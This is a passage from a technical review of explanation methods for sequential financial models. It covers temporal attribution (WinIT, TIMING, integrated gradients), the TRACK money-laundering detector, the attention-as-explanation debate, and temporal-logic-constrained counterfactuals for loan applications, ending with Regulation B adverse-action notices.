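A delay of two steps was enough to make FIT useless. This is a serious problem for detecting account takeover, where a password change may matter only once a transfer follows. WinIT needs a window long enough to cover the delay. Leung and colleagues used ten steps, but Feedzai found influential events up to 20 steps back.

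On MIMIC-III, masking the 50 top-ranked readings of each patient lowered the AUC by 0.099 with WinIT, 0.082 with Dynamask, 0.073 with FIT and 0.020 with integrated gradients. The researchers masked each selected reading and every later value of the same feature. Methods that select early readings therefore had more data masked than integrated gradients, which mostly selected recent ones. The researchers also tried stopping the mask once the feature had changed by one standard deviation, and fixing the total number of masked values. WinIT still ranked first, but the order of the gradient and removal methods changed.

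### Temporal integrated gradients and TIMING

Integrated gradients moves all inputs from the baseline to their actual values together. The software library that Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, describes includes a version for time series that changes only the newest reading. Temporal integrated gradients cuts the series off at time t, keeps all earlier readings at their actual values, and computes

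TIGₜ,ᵢ = (xₜ,ᵢ − x̄ₜ,ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x̄ₜ + α(xₜ − x̄ₜ))/∂xₜ,ᵢ dα

where x̄ₜ is the baseline for the newest reading. Every input on the path has a real past. But in the smooth toy model, f = 0.1 + 0.8 · p · t, the password change gets 0 because no transfer has happened yet, and the transfer later gets the whole 0.8. An analyst would face the same gap as with a row-based explanation of Feedzai's model.

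TIMING, by Jang and colleagues, changes random stretches of the series and leaves the rest as it was. Their criticism of the ordinary path is that it shrinks all values in proportion when the baseline is zero. The pattern over time stays the same, so the method never measures what happens when part of that pattern disappears, and many of the shrunken series are unlike any real data. TIMING uses a mask M, with 1 for cells that move from zero to their actual value and 0 for cells that stay at their actual value:

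Aₜ,d(M) = xₜ,d · ∫₀¹ ∂F(α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x)/∂xₜ,d dα

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication, and F is the probability of the predicted class. The attribution is the average over random masks that include the cell. To save time, the software draws a new mask at each point of the path instead of computing a full integral for every mask. Explaining one patient takes about 0.04 seconds.

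In the toy model, the password change gets an attribution of 0.8 when the mask covers only that event and 0.4 when the mask also covers the transfer. If the two kinds of mask are equally common, its average is 0.6. The transfer also gets 0.6, so the attributions add up to 1.2, although the score rose by only 0.8. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING gives up completeness. A bank that needs attributions to add up to the change in score would have to use the ordinary version.

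### When positive and negative attributions cancel

Jang and colleagues also criticize the usual masking test, which removes all top-ranked cells at once. Suppose four cells contribute +0.30, −0.25, +0.06 and +0.05 to a score. If a method correctly ranks them by size, the test removes +0.30 and −0.25 first, and the score changes by only 0.05. A poor ranking that puts +0.06 and +0.05 first changes the score by 0.11, so it does better on the test.

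Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes one cell at a time and adds up the changes:

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

where xₖ is the input without its k top-ranked cells and the bars mean the sum of absolute changes over all classes. For a single score, the correct ranking now gets 0.55 and the poor one 0.11. A companion measure removes the lowest-ranked cells first and should stay small.

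On MIMIC-III the two kinds of test gave very different results.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after masking 20% of cells at once (lower is better) | CPD over 50 cells (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 99.1% | 0.015 |
| WinIT | 98.9% | 0.020 |
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.052 |
| Learned perturbations | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| Contrastive perturbations | 92.1% | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |
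| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

In this test, integrated gradients ranked cells by the absolute value of their attributions. When Jang and colleagues instead masked the 10% of cells with the most positive attributions, 85.5% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 97.4% under the absolute ranking. Both rankings used the same attributions, so the difference came entirely from masking cells with the same sign together. This is good evidence for the criticism. A bank that removes events in bulk to test a method should separate those that raise the score from those that lower it.

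CPD also has weaknesses. It adds up every swing in the prediction, so a ranking that alternates between positive and negative cells can raise the total. Jang and colleagues warn against using signs this way. CPD also replaces single cells and leaves later readings in place. WinIT is designed to find when information first arrived, and the later readings often still contain that information. This probably explains part of WinIT's low score, and why it clearly beat integrated gradients when Leung and colleagues masked the later values too.

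TIMING's improvement over integrated gradients is also small on the hospital data. CPD rose from 0.342 to 0.366 with zero as the replacement (standard error 0.021 for each), and from 0.172 to 0.177 with average values. On other data, the gains ranged from 1% for a freezer's power use to 110% for boiler sensor readings. Plain integrated gradients did well against methods designed for time series, which is the stronger result for payments.

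### From heart rates to merchant codes

Dynamask replaces a reading with an average of nearby ones, which suits a heart rate but not a payment. Merchant codes can't be averaged, and a payment's amount has little to do with the amounts around it. Learning the replacement can avoid the choice of neighbours, but Enguehard's network still outputs numbers that the mask blends with the actual value, and merchant codes can't be blended. Dynamask, learned perturbations and TIMING also need gradients, which Feedzai could not always get from clients' models, while FIT and WinIT need only the model's outputs.

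Their generators would need changes, however, because both draw readings from normal distributions and a card payment consists mostly of categories. A bank could use a transformer that predicts the next transaction and draws actual merchant codes, but then it has to trust that model too. If a customer pays €900 in rent on the first of every month, a generator that hasn't learned this pattern might replace the rent with a €60 purchase, and the explanation would present an expected payment as a surprise. A generator trained on histories that include fraud may follow a suspicious password change with another suspicious transfer, so replacing the real transfer barely lowers the score.

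Testing the explanations may not reveal such errors. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain predictions from heart recordings by generating replacements for whole waves of a heartbeat. They checked whether real values fell within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should. The largest gaps between the actual and expected frequencies were 23 to 40 percentage points, and the generator was badly calibrated on the data where the attributions scored best.

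The test's result also depends on which replacements it uses. On synthetic data, the correlation between GRAIL's attributions and the model's response was 0.872 with generated replacements and −0.184 with simple ones. For integrated gradients, it was −0.288 with generated replacements and 0.568 with simple ones. A bank should check its generator directly against held-out payments and test attributions with more than one kind of replacement.

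FIT needs no generator to compute the total shift caused by a payment, which is the difference between the scores before and after it, because both histories are real. But both scores must estimate the same quantity, as they do when a model tracks a patient's risk of death through a hospital stay or a borrower's risk of default. Many fraud models instead estimate whether the current payment is fraudulent, so consecutive scores concern different payments. FIT is therefore much better suited to account-level scores.

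### Readings, regions and whole transactions

Even a faithful attribution may be of little use if it scores units that mean nothing to the user. Menadjiev and colleagues give the example of two points in a heartbeat that have the same voltage but belong to different waves. A cardiologist reads the waves, so a high score for "sample 137" doesn't identify the medical evidence. GRAIL therefore scores named waves, and scores the patient's age and sex separately. For a model that detects an enlarged heart chamber, age had a larger average attribution than any wave. Scoring age separately would also help with Feedzai's data, where TimeSHAP can change a customer's age for a single login.

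De Felice and colleagues go further and argue that the model itself should use its users' concepts. They distinguish structural opacity, where people can't follow a model's computations, from semantic opacity, where they can't relate those computations to anything they understand. In their example, an engineer monitors a machine through its temperature but thinks in terms of overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear. Attribution can identify the temperature readings that influenced the prediction, but the engineer still has to work out what those readings mean.

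Their proposed model first estimates such concepts from the data, then predicts how they develop, and bases its output on them. Training requires concept labels at many time steps, including future ones, so that "thermal stress" keeps its meaning from one step to the next. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that expert labels are expensive and suggest labelling only some time steps or using language models for part of the labelling.

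Whole transactions avoid part of this problem, because a fraud analyst can check "a €900 transfer to a new payee on Tuesday" and discuss it with the customer, which isn't possible with a single voltage sample. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that inputs may already match the concepts people reason with, although they doubt this for financial time series. Their doubt seems more justified for share prices than for payments.

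Cell-level scores lose some of this advantage. In one of Feedzai's alerts, for example, the highest-ranked cell was an empty transaction type. Many concepts analysts use, such as "account takeover", also span several events, so analysts given separate scores have to recognize the pattern themselves. A bank could group such events before computing attributions, provided it knows the pattern in advance.

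The other part of the criticism applies even when every event is clear. De Felice and colleagues point out that an explanation computed after the prediction comes from a separate procedure, so it may not match what the model used.

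## Money laundering detection with TRACK: explanations read from inside the model

A bank can avoid a separate explanation procedure by building a model in which the numbers used to compute the score also show which events mattered. But an analyst needs to know whether such a number shows what the score depended on, or only which events the model weighted or stored information about in an intermediate step.

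*TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2027) describes a money laundering detector of this kind. Similar signals come from fraud-detection networks that weight past events by attention and from state space models that adjust how strongly each event updates their memory.

### Learning from accounts without labelled transactions

Investigators usually open cases on accounts, although the evidence may be in only a few transactions. Many detectors, like most credit models, receive only totals and averages. One suspicious transfer among hundreds of ordinary ones can have little effect on these figures, and an explanation can't attribute the prediction to individual transactions that the model never received.

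TRACK uses multiple instance learning, in which each training label belongs to a group of items and not to any single item. Here, a group is one account's transactions within a time window, and its label is positive if at least one transaction is suspicious. The model computes an account's score in four steps:

1. Describe each transaction by up to 50 numbers. Six concern the transfer itself, such as its amount and direction. Another 22 compare it with the account's earlier behaviour, and 22 more do the same for the account on the other side.
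2. Use a small network to turn each transaction into a vector h with d values, where d is 64 or 128. The network handles every transaction separately.
3. For each of the d positions, keep the largest value that any transaction has there. This step is called max pooling.
4. Multiply the pooled values by learned weights, add a constant and convert the result into a probability.

The pooled value at each position comes only from the transaction with the largest value there, so training adjusts the network through that transaction alone. Over many accounts, the network learns which transactions distinguish suspicious accounts from others, even though no individual transaction is labelled.

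### Two numbers for each transaction

Let β be the weights and b the constant in the last step. The account's score before conversion into a probability, called the logit, is

ℓ = Σⱼ βⱼ z[j] + b, with z[j] = the largest h[j] of any transaction

Every pooled value comes from one transaction, so the sum splits exactly. The contribution of transaction e is

c(e) = Σ βⱼ z[j], over the positions j where e has the largest value

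and the contributions add up to ℓ − b. Lim and colleagues also compute a ranking score:

s(e) = Σⱼ βⱼ hₑ[j] + b

The ranking score for a transaction e is the logit the account would have if e were its only transaction. The paper keeps ranking scores separate from contributions because the model never adds up the ranking scores, so they don't explain the account's score. The contributions reflect the model's computation, but at most d transactions can have a nonzero contribution, so contributions can't rank a busy account's whole history for review.

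A small example shows how much the two can differ. It has three transfers, two positions, weights of 1 and a constant of −4. The pooled values are both 3, so the logit is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

| Transfer | Vector h | Ranking score | Contribution | Fall in logit if deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 3) | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

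Transfer C ranks first but contributes nothing, because A and B each exceed it at one position. All three transfers have equal Shapley values, calculated here by setting the pooled values to zero for an account with no transfers.

The contributions therefore account exactly for the prediction, but they don't measure the effect of removing a transaction. Removing A lowers the first pooled value from 3 to C's 2, not to zero. If two suspicious transfers are identical, one gets all the credit and the other gets none, even though deleting either changes nothing. A bank could correct for this with almost no extra work by also storing the second-largest value at each position. The weighted gap between the two largest values gives the effect of deletion without rerunning the model, as long as the other transactions' descriptions stay the same.

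The descriptions often won't stay the same, because each one draws on the account's past. Suppose €5,000 arrives and €4,900 leaves an hour later. The outgoing transfer looks suspicious because of the incoming one, but the explanation may attribute the whole effect to the outgoing transfer, much as a row-based explanation does with the latest event. The contribution shows which transactions supplied the score but not which of the 50 numbers mattered, so an analyst still has to work out why.

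### Order enters only through the features

Max pooling discards the order of the transactions, since the largest value is the same in any order. If the descriptions contained only the type of event, TRACK couldn't distinguish a password change before a transfer from one after it.

The descriptions restore some of this information. They include the time since the last incoming transfer and the ratio of the current amount to that transfer's amount, both calculated from past transactions only, so money that arrives and then leaves looks different from money that leaves and then arrives. Another feature records how often similar amounts have occurred before. Without it, the model could have trouble detecting structuring, where launderers split a large sum into many small payments, because a maximum doesn't grow when a pattern recurs.

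The model can thus use only the kinds of order that its designers anticipated. This restriction may not reduce accuracy much, since order mattered little on most of the banking datasets in earlier tests, although none of those tests involved laundering.

### Tests on five transaction networks

Lim and colleagues used three synthetic banking datasets, a set of real Bitcoin transfers (Elliptic++) and HOFINET, a private dataset of 4.7 million transactions from a real interbank network. All five datasets flag individual transactions. They marked an account as positive in a time window if it took part in at least one flagged transaction, then hid the flags from TRACK. They trained on the earliest 60% of the period and tested on the last 20%.

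The table shows average precision, which summarizes the share of alerts that are correct as one goes down the ranked list of accounts. A random ranking would score about equal to the share of positive cases.

| Dataset | Positive cases | Best other method with account labels | TRACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld (synthetic) | 0.46% | 0.212 | 0.467 |
| AMLNet (synthetic) | 2.25% | 0.761 | 0.929 |
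| AMLSim (synthetic) | 4.23% | 0.839 | 0.998 |
| Elliptic++ (real) | 5.24% | 0.331 | 0.433 |
| HOFINET (real) | 1.31% | 0.648 | 0.672 |

TRACK's large gains are on synthetic data. On Elliptic++, the other method's results varied so much between training runs that the difference isn't statistically clear. On HOFINET, the gain is small and disappears for a team that can review 1,000 accounts. In that case, TRACK found 27.1% of the suspicious accounts and the best other method found 27.6%.

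The researchers then checked how often the ranking score put a flagged transaction first in accounts that had one. Multi-GIN, a graph network, had the advantage of being trained on the flags.

| Dataset | Random order | TRACK | Multi-GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld | 32.9% | 76.2% | 79.1% |
| AMLNet | 5.3% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| AMLSim | 3.8% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Elliptic++ | 90.1% | 92.7% | 95.2% |
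| HOFINET | 46.3% | 84.3% | 81.9% |

Elliptic++ is a weak test of ranking because many of its positive accounts have only flagged transactions. The other four results are impressive for a model trained without transaction labels. Detecting accounts well doesn't guarantee ranking their transactions well. FraudGT, a graph transformer trained on the flags, had the second-highest average precision for accounts on AMLworld but ranked the transactions within them no better than chance.

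However, Lim and colleagues compared only the ranking score with the flags, not the exact contributions, which explain the account's score. Even a match with the flags wouldn't establish faithfulness, since C in the example could be the flagged transfer and still have no effect on the score.

The researchers labeled an account positive if it had at least one flagged transaction. This also suits the model, because multiple instance learning assumes the same rule. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that real investigators may open a case because of a combination of transfers or information from outside the bank. A positive label doesn't establish guilt, because a flagged transfer marks both the sender and the recipient.

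A simpler version of the model gives each transaction a single score and uses the highest one as the account's score. Because the top-ranked transaction alone determines the result, the ranking is also the explanation. Average precision was slightly higher than TRACK's on HOFINET (0.693 against 0.672) and AMLworld, but it fell to 0.529 on AMLNet and 0.234 on Elliptic++. For a bank, this version is worth trying first, since its explanation is clearer and it may be no less accurate.

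### Attention weights in a fraud network

Lim and colleagues also tried replacing the maximum with attention, and accuracy was similar on four of the five datasets. Attention keeps some information from every transaction, and its weights look like a ready-made explanation.

Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Users' Behavior Sequences with Hierarchical Explainable Network for Cross-domain Fraud Detection*, use the weights in this way. Their network looks for payments with stolen cards on an e-commerce platform. It reads up to ten events, such as registrations, logins and payments, each with 56 fields. It first turns each event into a vector eₜ of length k, then combines the past events:

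aₜ = ⟨f₂(eₜ), f₃(eₜ)⟩ / √k

uₜ = exp(aₜ) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

s = Σₜ uₜ f₁(eₜ)

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are small learned layers, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the value-by-value products of two vectors. The weights uₜ are positive and add up to 1. Another network combines the summary s with the current payment to produce the fraud score.

The formula for aₜ includes neither the current payment nor the event's position. A password change therefore has the same aₜ whether a large transfer or a coffee purchase follows, and shuffling the past events leaves s unchanged unless their fields record the time. Still, the network beat two LSTM-based models in all four countries tested. This suggests that order may matter less in card fraud than expected, but the networks also differ in how they combine the fields of an event, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

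Zhu and colleagues illustrate the weights with one fraud case that scored 0.97. Its history consists of a registration and four payment attempts. Right after registering, the customer used a card from a number range with five earlier frauds. The third attempt used a changed expiry date, which the researchers interpret as a trick to make the card look new. All four attempts were for the same item, and all failed an extra identity check.

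The weights do little to narrow down which events mattered, although the account of the fraud is convincing. This version of the network has two parts, one trained on data from two countries and one specific to the country being analysed. The first part gave most weight to events 1, 2 and 4, and the second to events 2 to 5, so together they highlight the entire history. The researchers based their account on the contents of the events, and an analyst could have done the same without the weights.

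A separate linear term in the same network gives a clearer signal. It adds one learned number to the logit for each field value of the current payment. One of the highest numbers was for a card issuer with 602 frauds in 607 payments. These numbers are true contributions to the logit, but they leave out earlier payments, and the current payment's fields also affect the score through the rest of the network.

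### Is attention an explanation?

An attention weight is only one factor in an event's contribution to the score. Suppose the final layer is linear and a login has a weight of 0.7, while a password change has a weight of 0.3. Before weighting, the login's vector would add 0.1 to the score and the password change's would add 2. The login then contributes 0.07 and the password change 0.6, so the event with the smaller weight contributes more. The weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether an event is evidence for or against fraud.

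Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much this matters in practice, mostly using models that classify text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give two kinds of evidence against using attention weights as explanations. First, the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of each word's importance. For a recurrent network classifying film reviews, their rank correlation was 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the effects of removing single words. Second, they could replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. One negative review scored 0.01 with the most weight on "waste", and still scored 0.01 after they shifted the weight to "was".

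Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set individual attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it left the model's decision unchanged in at least 84% of cases on each of four datasets. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences can each be enough to identify a topic, but it doesn't explain their other result. In 10 of 16 models, for more than half of the texts, removing items in order of their gradients changed the decision with fewer removals than removing them in order of their attention weights. They conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

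Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that Jain and Wallace searched for replacement weights separately for each text, detached from the layers that normally compute attention. A model learns its attention together with its other layers, and Jain and Wallace didn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. In a history with two password changes, weight on either one could support the same score, and both would be real evidence.

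To test whether trained attention weights contain useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed them on a simpler model that reads each word separately. On hospital records, this model's F1 score for detecting diabetes was 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the original network's weights. It was only 0.503 with weights from a rival network, trained to make the same predictions while attending to different words. The original weights were therefore far from arbitrary, but Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the existence of such a rival should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. In their view, whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on if the user wants a plausible account or a faithful one.

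A bank validator needs a faithful explanation, so the critics of attention-based explanations have the stronger case here. Attention weights show which events the model weighted most heavily, which can suggest what to check first, but only changing those events shows whether the score depended on them. Capital One has since run a test of this kind on user histories.

The credibility of attention weights also depends on the type of model. In a recurrent network, the vector for one event already contains information about its neighbours, so its weight doesn't refer to that event alone. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that keeps words separate, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Zhu's fraud network also encodes each event separately, which makes its weights somewhat more credible than those of a transformer, where the vectors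 mix more with every layer. Attention rollout, one of several remedies described in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace the mixture back to the inputs, but it still doesn't show whether an event raised or lowered the prediction.

*CVTA* (2026), which introduces a model for irregular time series, reports that removing the variables with the lowest weights barely changed the average error, and concludes that the weights are faithful. But the average error can stay nearly the same even if some predictions improve and others get worse.

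*Explainable Self-Attention Modeling for Financial Vulnerability Prediction* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains its model's scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that Nubank set aside, rather than with attention weights. The model uses NatWest customers' weekly records to predict who receives social benefits. Variable income and irregular pay had the largest attributions in correct positive predictions. The model applies attention to the 24 features of a single week and treats each week as independent, so its explanations can't show that one event followed another.

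### Step sizes in a state space model

A state space model reads events one at a time, like a recurrent network, but updates its hidden state by a simpler rule. In Mamba, a widely used version, each event determines its own step size Δ. With a single number as the hidden state, the rule is roughly

hₜ = exp(−Δₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ · Bₜ · xₜ

where Bₜ also depends on the event. A large step erases more of the old state and writes more of the new event into it, while a step near zero skips the event.

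*User-Centric Modeling of Transactional Sequences with Explainable State Space Models* (Palagin, 2026) plots these steps for 16 clients from each of three datasets. On the banking datasets, Age and MBD, the normalized step size stays between 0.75 and 1.0. On the Taobao shopping data, it dips sharply at particular events. Palagin concludes that the model skips casual browsing and concentrates on purchases and items added to the cart, but treats all bank transactions much alike.

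The step size shows how strongly the model stored an event when it arrived, not whether the score depended on it. In the simplified rule, the share of event j's update that survives to the end of the history is

exp(−(Δⱼ₊₁ + … + Δₙ))

If every step is 0.5, an update made ten events before the end shrinks to 0.7% of its original size, yet the plot shows the same step for that event as for the latest one. The final layer may also not use what the model stored. Palagin's model starts from a summary of the client, which another network computed from the transactions, rather than from an empty state, so events can influence the score through that summary without this showing in the step sizes.

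The flat curves on bank data may also be due more to this model than to banking. Its accuracy on Age was 0.386, compared with 0.25 for guessing and about 0.63 for the GRU that Osin and colleagues tested. If the model learned little about which transactions matter, it would have little basis for skipping any of them.

Palagin also computed integrated gradients for the same clients, and on MBD the currency of a transaction was by far the most important feature. He infers that foreign-currency payments accompany certain bank products. But Burakov reports that 99.9% of transactions in a public sample of MBD share one currency. The 16 clients have about 340 transactions in total, at an average of 21 per history, so their histories may include no foreign payments. A more likely reason for the result is the all-zero baseline, because even a field that never changes can receive attribution if the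 vector for its usual value differs from zero.

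## Loan application records: counterfactual histories that obey the order of events

A refused applicant who wants to know what would have led to approval needs a counterfactual explanation instead of an attribution. For a table row, the usual method searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the desired outcome

On a sequence, this search can return a history that could never have happened.

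### An offer before the review

Lenders log the steps of each loan application. Suppose one log contains an application, a request for missing documents, a reminder, the arrival of the documents, a review and a phone call, in that order. A model predicts that the application will fail.

An analyst can apply a method made for table rows by giving each position in the history its own column, so that event 3 is "reminder". The search can then replace "reminder" with any value that has occurred in that column before. One such value is "offer", because in quick cases the bank reviews the application immediately and makes an offer as the third event. Putting "offer" in this history makes it impossible, since the bank would be making its offer before it has the documents or has reviewed the application. The new history could still look like an excellent explanation, because each value is normal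 for its column and this single change could easily switch the prediction to success.

Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues give a similar example in *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024). A customer, Bob, asks for €15,000 without stating a purpose, and answers the bank's request for missing information only after a reminder. Three of the four counterfactuals are possible: Bob states a purpose and asks for €12,000, he has a better credit score, or he answers the first email at once. The fourth is impossible because he submits his documents before creating the application.

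### An order rule and the automaton that checks it

Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints*, prevent such results with rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. Its main operators are X (at the next event), F (at some later point) and U (until). One of their rules allows a manual check only after an automatic one. The equivalent for the loan log is

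(not offer) U review

The rule requires the bank to review the application at some point and to make no offer before then. A history with neither a review nor an offer breaks it, so the rule is too strict for an application still waiting for review. A looser version also accepts any history without an offer.

Software converts the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one event at a time and is always in one of a few states, here "waiting", "satisfied" or "failed". It starts in "waiting" and stays there until it reads a review, which moves it to "satisfied", or an offer, which moves it to "failed". After that, its state doesn't change. A history obeys the rule if the automaton ends in "satisfied".

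| Position | Original history | State | Altered history | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application | Waiting | Application | Waiting |
| 2 | Document request | Waiting | Document request | Waiting |
| 3 | Reminder | Waiting | Offer | Failed |
| 4 | Documents received | Waiting | Documents received | Failed |
| 5 | Review | Satisfied | Review | Failed |
| 6 | Phone call | Satisfied | Phone call | Failed |

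*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) explains such results by holding some events fixed and letting others vary. In the altered history, holding the first three events fixed guarantees failure whatever the other events are, but changing only the offer can repair the history. These explanations concern the rule rather than a model's score, so they would suit a bank's fixed lending rules.

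### A search that changes only what the rule permits

Buliga's 2025 method uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate histories over many rounds:

1. Start with real histories close to the original, or random ones if there are too few.
2. Give each candidate a cost. It grows if the prediction is still the unwanted one, with the number and share of changed events, and with the distance to the nearest real history.
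3. Keep the better half.
4. Combine pairs of candidates. Copy every event that the rule names from the original, and fill each other position from one of the two parents. If the chosen parent has an event there that the rule names, use the original event instead.
5. Change each event with a probability of 0.2, choosing only replacements that have occurred at that position before and that the rule permits.
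6. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or until the candidates stop improving.

The fifth step has two versions. aPriori never changes or introduces an event that the rule names. Online runs the automaton up to the current position and accepts any replacement that leads to the same next state. So in the loan log, only Online can change the phone call after the review into an offer, and neither version can put an offer in the third position.

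Buliga and colleagues prove that a history that obeys the rule still obeys it after either version of the fifth step and after the combination step. The proof doesn't cover a random starting candidate that breaks the rule and remains in the final list, so a bank should run the automaton on that list again.

The guarantee also excludes some possible histories. Neither version can move the first review earlier, because that would change the automaton's state at that point, so an auditor couldn't use these steps to test whether a faster review would have changed the prediction. The method also requires the original history to obey the rule, keeps the number of events fixed, and changes only their types, not their amounts or dates.

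In the published cost formula, changing the prediction lowers the cost by 1, but each changed event adds more than 0.5. Other things being equal, a successful history with two changes has a higher cost than the unchanged original, so the software must ensure in some other way that the prediction changes. The formula also adds 0.5 when a candidate obeys the rule, although every other term is a penalty. If the software follows the formula as printed, it penalised the standard genetic algorithm in the comparison for obeying the rule.

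### Fewer changes, less variety

Buliga and colleagues ran their tests on a synthetic log of 4,800 insurance claims and two real loan logs, BPIC2012 with 4,685 applications and BPIC2017 with 31,413. Osin and colleagues also used BPIC2017, a log of loan negotiations, in their shuffling tests. For each setting, Buliga and colleagues trained a tree model, drew 15 test histories and requested 5 to 20 counterfactuals for each history.

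They compared their method with a standard genetic algorithm that included the rule only in the formula it minimizes, and with "mutate and retry", which repeats each random change until the result satisfies the rule. The table shows the average number of changed events, then the search time in seconds on an M1 computer. The percentage is the share of event types that appear in the rule.

| Loan log | Standard | Mutate and retry | aPriori | Online |
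|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC2012, 10% | 7.69 / 25 | 6.95 / 90 | 6.79 / 12 | 6.97 / 17 |
| BPIC2012, 50% | 7.83 / 535 | 5.55 / 1,500 | 3.52 / 451 | 4.11 / 780 |
| BPIC2017, 10% | 6.95 / 29 | 5.60 / 78 | 5.20 / 57 | 5.85 / 65 |
| BPIC2017, 50% | 7.11 / 288 | 2.06 / 566 | 1.06 / 261 | 2.16 / 463 |

The standard algorithm obeyed the rules in 80% to 99% of cases on average, depending on how many event types the rules named. All methods returned as many counterfactuals as requested, but the paper doesn't separately report how many changed the prediction. It reports the share of events changed, but those values can't be right. The share for the standard algorithm on BPIC2017 is 0.59, whereas seven changes in a history of 20 to 35 events would be at most 0.35.

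Part of aPriori's advantage is built in, since it can't change the events named in the rule. But the standard algorithm could have made the same changes. If one change was enough on BPIC2017, the standard algorithm's average of seven reflects a poor search and is little evidence of how many changes the model required. The restriction also reduced the average difference between counterfactuals from 0.61 to 0.11 in that setting. On the claims log, where histories are short, aPriori made slightly more changes than the standard algorithm when the rule named few event types.

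Buliga's group labelled the loan histories by whether an offer was accepted or declined, which can depend on the customer as well as the bank, so none of this tests a credit score. Even if replacing a reminder with a phone call changes the predicted outcome, the call might not have secured the loan.

### Rules learned from past cases

In the 2025 study, the user supplies the rules. In 2024, Buliga and colleagues extracted rules from five sets of real logs, including the same two loan logs. For most logs, they kept rules with at least 90% support in the training histories and discarded the histories that broke them. They added the share of obeyed rules to the formula for scoring candidates and protected the events named in the rules when combining candidates.

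The resulting counterfactuals obeyed more rules and were generally closer to the original, but took longer to find. They were still not guaranteed to obey every rule, because the random changes could overwrite an event that a rule required. For example, if documents must directly follow an application, the published procedure could replace the documents with another event.

Learned rules also don't distinguish impossible sequences from unusual ones. If 92% of applicants received no more than one reminder, a 90% threshold would rule out a second reminder, even though 8% of applicants received one. A bank should require counterfactual histories to obey the rules that its software or the law enforces, and treat common patterns as preferences.

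Obeying many rules at once is much harder. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (Stevens, De Smedt and colleagues, 2024) extracted 49 rules from BPIC2012 and generated counterfactuals with a neural network trained to produce realistic histories. Without the rules in training and search, none of the counterfactuals obeyed all 49. With a penalty for breaking them, 34.9% did, but these had an average length of 56 events and differed from the original by about 43 edits, which makes each one practically a different application.

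### Rewriting the past or adding to it

An auditor can reasonably ask what changes to a case's history would have changed its score. If changing a reminder to a phone call reverses many predictions, the model depends on how bank staff handled the case, and the auditor may object to that.

An applicant can't use such an answer as advice. Bob can no longer reply to the first email on time, though he can still apply for a smaller loan. Advice has to keep every past event and add future ones:

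find y₁, …, yₖ such that f(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₖ) = approval at time t + τ, at the lowest cost to the applicant

Here t is today and τ is the time the new events take. Buliga's 2025 method can't solve this problem as it stands, because it keeps the sequence length fixed. The search should also add only events that the applicant controls, such as sending documents, and not the bank's decisions, such as a review or an offer. It should compare the result with waiting, since a missed payment may count for less after six months even if the applicant does nothing.

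Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse. *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) found no existing method that accounted for the time relationship between features and actions. In an example from *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), a lender refuses Alice a loan and advises her to get a degree, but the requirements may have changed by the time she graduates. New advice at that point doesn't fully help, because the requirements can change again while she follows it.

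Other applicants can also make the advice unreliable. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulates many people competing for a limited resource over many time steps. If a bank can fund only 100 loans and 300 refused applicants all reach last year's cut-off, most of them will be refused again. A bank should therefore give its advice an expiry date, or promise to honour the advice until a stated date.

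### What lenders must tell a refused applicant

Regulation B implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended it, effective July 21, 2026. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the main changes concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs. Lenders must still explain why they refuse an application.

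The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. After a refusal, the lender must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. These must be the principal reasons and accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. A lender that had enough data to decide can't give "incomplete application" as the reason for a refusal, even if documents were missing.

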